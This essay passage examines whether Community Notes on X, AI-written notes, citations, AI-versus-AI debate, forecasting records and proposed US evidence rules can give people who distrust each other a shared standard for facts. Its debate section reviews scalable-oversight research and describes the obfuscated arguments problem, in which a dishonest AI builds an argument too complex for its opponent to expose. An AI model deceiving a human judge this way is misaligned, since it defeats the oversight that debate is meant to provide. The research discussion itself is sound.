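X displayed only about 11% of the notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, and the rate was lowest on the most divisive subjects. It displayed 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, warns that the algorithm may neglect verifiable but contentious claims.

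Renée DiResta gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). An influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press website updating its California vote counts, and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AIs submitted Community Notes, but none got enough support from both sides to appear. Such failures seem to be common. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study in which the system missed the vast majority of false claims about the midterms.

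X doesn't display some notes for a reason unrelated to party. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that it predicts ratings better with two axes than with one. The first axis resembles left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news. Some notes with at least 100 ratings hardly divided raters politically. Of these, X displayed 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

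If this reading of the second axis is right, two people with the same politics can disagree about whether a health agency's figures count as evidence. Their standards differ, so a note that cites those figures can't settle the disagreement. The algorithm works best where raters already share a standard, as they do about scams. Adding a second axis wouldn't be enough to get these notes displayed, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions of the model.

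A note can also lose its approval. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that displaying a note can make later ratings of it more polarised, which may push it back below the threshold.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AIs have been able to write notes, but human raters still decide which ones X displays. An AI could therefore supply the reasoning without anyone having to trust the AI. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested this on X. Over three months, the study's AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and the study compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

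Raters on both sides preferred the AI's notes, but only mildly. On average, left-leaning raters judged AI notes "helpful" 80% of the time and human notes 68% of the time. For right-leaning raters, the averages were 73% and 67%. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining cases.

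Even so, X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. X lets AI writers work only on posts that enough users have flagged, so the AI usually wrote later than people did, and later notes receive fewer ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed about 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human ones.

Purnell's (2026) *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the think tank R Street Institute, reports what looks like the opposite result. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. But this compares 31,464 AI notes with every human note on X, whatever post it was about. The AIs wrote about posts that users had already flagged, and those posts may have been easier to correct or more likely to attract raters. Li and Bakker's comparison is therefore better evidence of how good the notes were.

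Purnell also reports that 88.8% of AI notes "succeeded", compared with 68.5% of human ones, counting only notes that X either displayed or rejected as unhelpful. These rates are a poor measure of whether AI notes can win over opponents, because they leave out notes that X held back when their support came from one side.

In October 2025, an MSNBC clip showed a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. The AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note that dated the video to 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note was wrong and never got the approval it needed. But some users could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Someone looking at a screenshot can't easily tell a draft from a note that both sides have approved.

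AI-written notes are also making Community Notes less independent of other AI fact-checks. Li and Bakker's AI note writer used Grok to gather its evidence, and Grok cites Community Notes in its answers, as it did with the video of the Tel Aviv airport. A user who finds that Grok and a note agree may be reading the same AI's research twice. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, and DiResta found that X runs the six dominant ones. Human raters still choose among the notes, but someone who distrusts X's owner has a new reason to wonder which notes the raters are offered.

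### Posts that are true

A note can be displayed only if it describes a post as misleading. Contributors may also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but Wack and Warren examined the scoring code and found that it excludes all of these from display, whatever their ratings.

Many of the posts that people doubt are true. Wack and Warren sampled requests from early 2026 in which users had asked Grok to check a post. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Some of these verdicts will be wrong, but the error would have to be large for true posts to be rare. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample. Raters marked 60.6% of these "helpful", compared with 50.0% of the critical notes.

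The absence of a note is therefore almost no evidence that a post is true. X displayed a critical note on 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true and 7.0% of those it judged false. These figures imply that Grok judged about 53% of the posts without a displayed note to be true, compared with 51.4% of all the posts. Someone who doubts a true post can't use Community Notes to find out that their opponents accept it too. Wack and Warren suggest testing confirming notes, which would be displayed if they met the same requirements as critical ones.

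### Sources that either side can trace

A person who distrusts an AI can still use its answer if the answer points to evidence they can check. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence at all.

A real citation may not support the claim attached to it. Suppose Daniel's AI tells him that the heart drug lowers mortality in people over 80, and links to the trial. The trial is real, but the researchers enrolled nobody over 75. Ruth would find this in the paper's description of its patients. Daniel might click the link, see a medical journal and be satisfied. An invented citation is easier to catch, because anyone who searches for it will find nothing.

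To use a source as a shared standard, a person has to open it, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the AI's claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) tested four AI search engines and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o with web search answered medical questions, about 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it gave. Companies have since replaced all these systems, so the studies are now more useful for their methods than for their figures.

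An opponent can test an AI's report without reading every source. If the report has 200 citations and a fifth of them fail to support its claims, someone who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 2% fail, the chance is about 19%. Two people who distrust each other could each pick ten, so neither would need to trust the other's choice.

Several proposals would make this quicker. Menick and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model to back each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. A program can confirm that the words appear on the page, but someone still has to read the surrounding text, because "the drug lowered deaths" could come from the sentence "No earlier study found that the drug lowered deaths." The research group Forethought goes further in its *Design sketches*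 on collective epistemics (2026), which proposes "provenance tracing" tools to show people where a claim came from and how reliable its sources are. The audit trail that Marchal and colleagues want from AI agents would serve much the same purpose.

A tool like this could also reveal that ten news articles all rely on one press release. It would probably use AI to find the passages, but its users wouldn't have to trust the AI, because they could read the passages themselves, which is much easier than searching 300 pages for the right sentence.

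Tracing a claim to its source won't settle a disagreement if people don't accept the source. Nora and Greg might trace a claim about restaurant jobs to a government payroll survey, and Greg might believe that officials adjust the survey to please the governor. They would at least know what they disagree about, and could look for evidence on how the agency runs its survey.

### Argument between AIs before a human judge

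Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AIs could argue for opposite answers while a person judges who is right. They hoped that lying would usually be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge could reach the right answer to a question too difficult to work out alone.

The idea could help with the 400-step argument that almost nobody could check without a mistake. If one AI defends the argument and the other says step 212 is wrong, the judge has to assess only that step. A person who is right about 99% of steps would nearly always judge it correctly. The judge needs patience and some ability to reason, but not an opinion on which AI is more reliable.

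*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The judges assessed disputed factual claims. Some heard two AIs argue opposite sides, while others consulted a single AI adviser (consultancy). Judgements were 10% more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. In a later version of the paper, which added claims about climate change, the advantage ranged from 4% to 10%.

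On the COVID-19 claims, debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics who had started out wrong. Debate can therefore bring both groups closer to the truth while widening the gap between them. Consultancy is a weak comparison, because the adviser usually has to argue for whichever side the researchers assign, even when that side is wrong. An ordinary assistant that set out the evidence for both sides might do better.

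Other experiments used judges with no stake in the answer, and their results were mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AIs debated questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found no benefit when people read arguments for two competing answers and then a round of replies. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), the judges were AIs. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but results were otherwise mixed.

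The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge had some facts that neither side could dispute. A debate about the minimum wage has no such text. If one AI quotes a study and the other calls the study biased, a judge who already distrusts economists may accept the charge without checking it.

A dishonest AI could also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). The honest AI may know that the conclusion is wrong, and even that one of the 400 steps must be at fault, but be unable to tell the judge which one, so the judge has nothing small enough to check.

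Judges may reach different verdicts even after a good debate. People who still disagree could borrow the rule behind Community Notes and accept an outcome only when judges from both sides reach it. Suppose one side's judges are right 80% of the time, the other's are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If one judge from each side hears a debate, they agree 56% of the time, and 86% of those shared verdicts are right. That is more accurate than either judge alone, but it leaves 44% of disputes unsettled.

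### Records of predictions

Judging an AI by its record of predictions requires even less of people, who only have to compare what it forecast with what happened. Goldman thinks such a record may be a novice's best evidence. But people need a way of scoring it that doesn't reward bluffing.

Suppose Alder forecasts a 70% chance that the river will cover the footpath by Sunday. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Alder scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the river covers the path and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

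A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. One such rule squares the difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% would score 0.30 and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. If Tom instead scored Alder by the plain difference, the 70% forecast would average 0.42 and the 100% forecast 0.30, so Alder would do better by exaggerating.

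AI forecasts now do well on this kind of test. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. People who trust only human experts and people who trust only AIs could both consult this record, and neither group would find much reason in it to ignore the other's forecasters. The tie was between teams, so it doesn't show that any one chatbot forecasts this well.

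Telling good forecasters apart takes many questions. Suppose Alder's average Brier score is 0.20 and Birch's is 0.18, and the difference between them on a single question typically varies by about 0.2. Tom would need around 400 questions before a gap of 0.02 was twice as large as the margin that chance would usually produce. At one question each Sunday on the footpath, that would take him nearly eight years. An organisation that asks hundreds of questions at once can make the same comparison in a season.

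Forecasting also requires an agreed way to decide what happened. Tom and Leila can check a forecast about the footpath by looking at it, but to check one about crime, they would have to agree on whose crime figures to accept.

A good forecasting record may not carry over to claims about the past. If historians disagree about whether a minister ordered a massacre, they can't simply wait for an outcome, as forecasters can. Testers could ask an AI about past events whose outcomes are now known, but its training data may include those outcomes. Judging old evidence is also a different skill from forecasting. Someone can be good at predicting elections from polls and economic data without being able to tell whether a letter from 1920 is a forgery. Newly found documents sometimes allow a real test, if people wrote down what they expected the documents to contain before reading them.

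Claims about causes are harder still, because people with conflicting theories can make the same forecast. Suppose restaurants in Nora and Greg's state employ 100,000 people. Nora thinks the economy will add 1,000 restaurant jobs this year and the higher minimum wage will eliminate none. Greg thinks the economy will add 3,000 and the minimum wage will eliminate 2,000. Both predict a total of 101,000 jobs. If they are exactly right, they will get the same score and still disagree about the minimum wage.

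They could test the two theories against each other by forecasting the result of an experiment. If a state raised the minimum wage in twenty counties chosen by lottery, Nora would predict about the same job growth there as elsewhere, while Greg would predict less. Drug companies run such trials all the time, so an AI could build up a track record on whether drugs work. Governments seldom choose economic policies by lottery, so an AI would have few chances to build one on the questions that divide Nora and Greg.

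### How courts handle it

Courts regularly have to settle disputes between people who don't share a standard for judging the evidence, and jurors often can't follow the reasoning behind it. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge lets an expert testify only if it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Because these requirements apply to expert witnesses, they don't cover an AI's output that a party offers without an expert to present it.

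Proposed Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, would close this gap. If a party offered machine output that would fall under Rule 702 had a witness given it, the judge could admit it only if it met that rule's four requirements. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. In its draft note, the committee suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether opponents and independent researchers have had enough access to test it.

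In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York state case, a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculations but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court put a simple investment question to Copilot on three computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. Neither side had to understand how Copilot worked to see that its answers varied. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI, and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

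Rule 707 would apply a similar test to both parties, but it wouldn't make them agree. A judge would decide whether the jury could hear the evidence, the jury would decide how much weight to give it, and the losing party would have to obey the judgment even if it still thought the AI was wrong. No one has that authority over people arguing about a post on X.

The rule is not in force. The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 to propose it in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would also have to approve it, and Congress could block it. On the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027.
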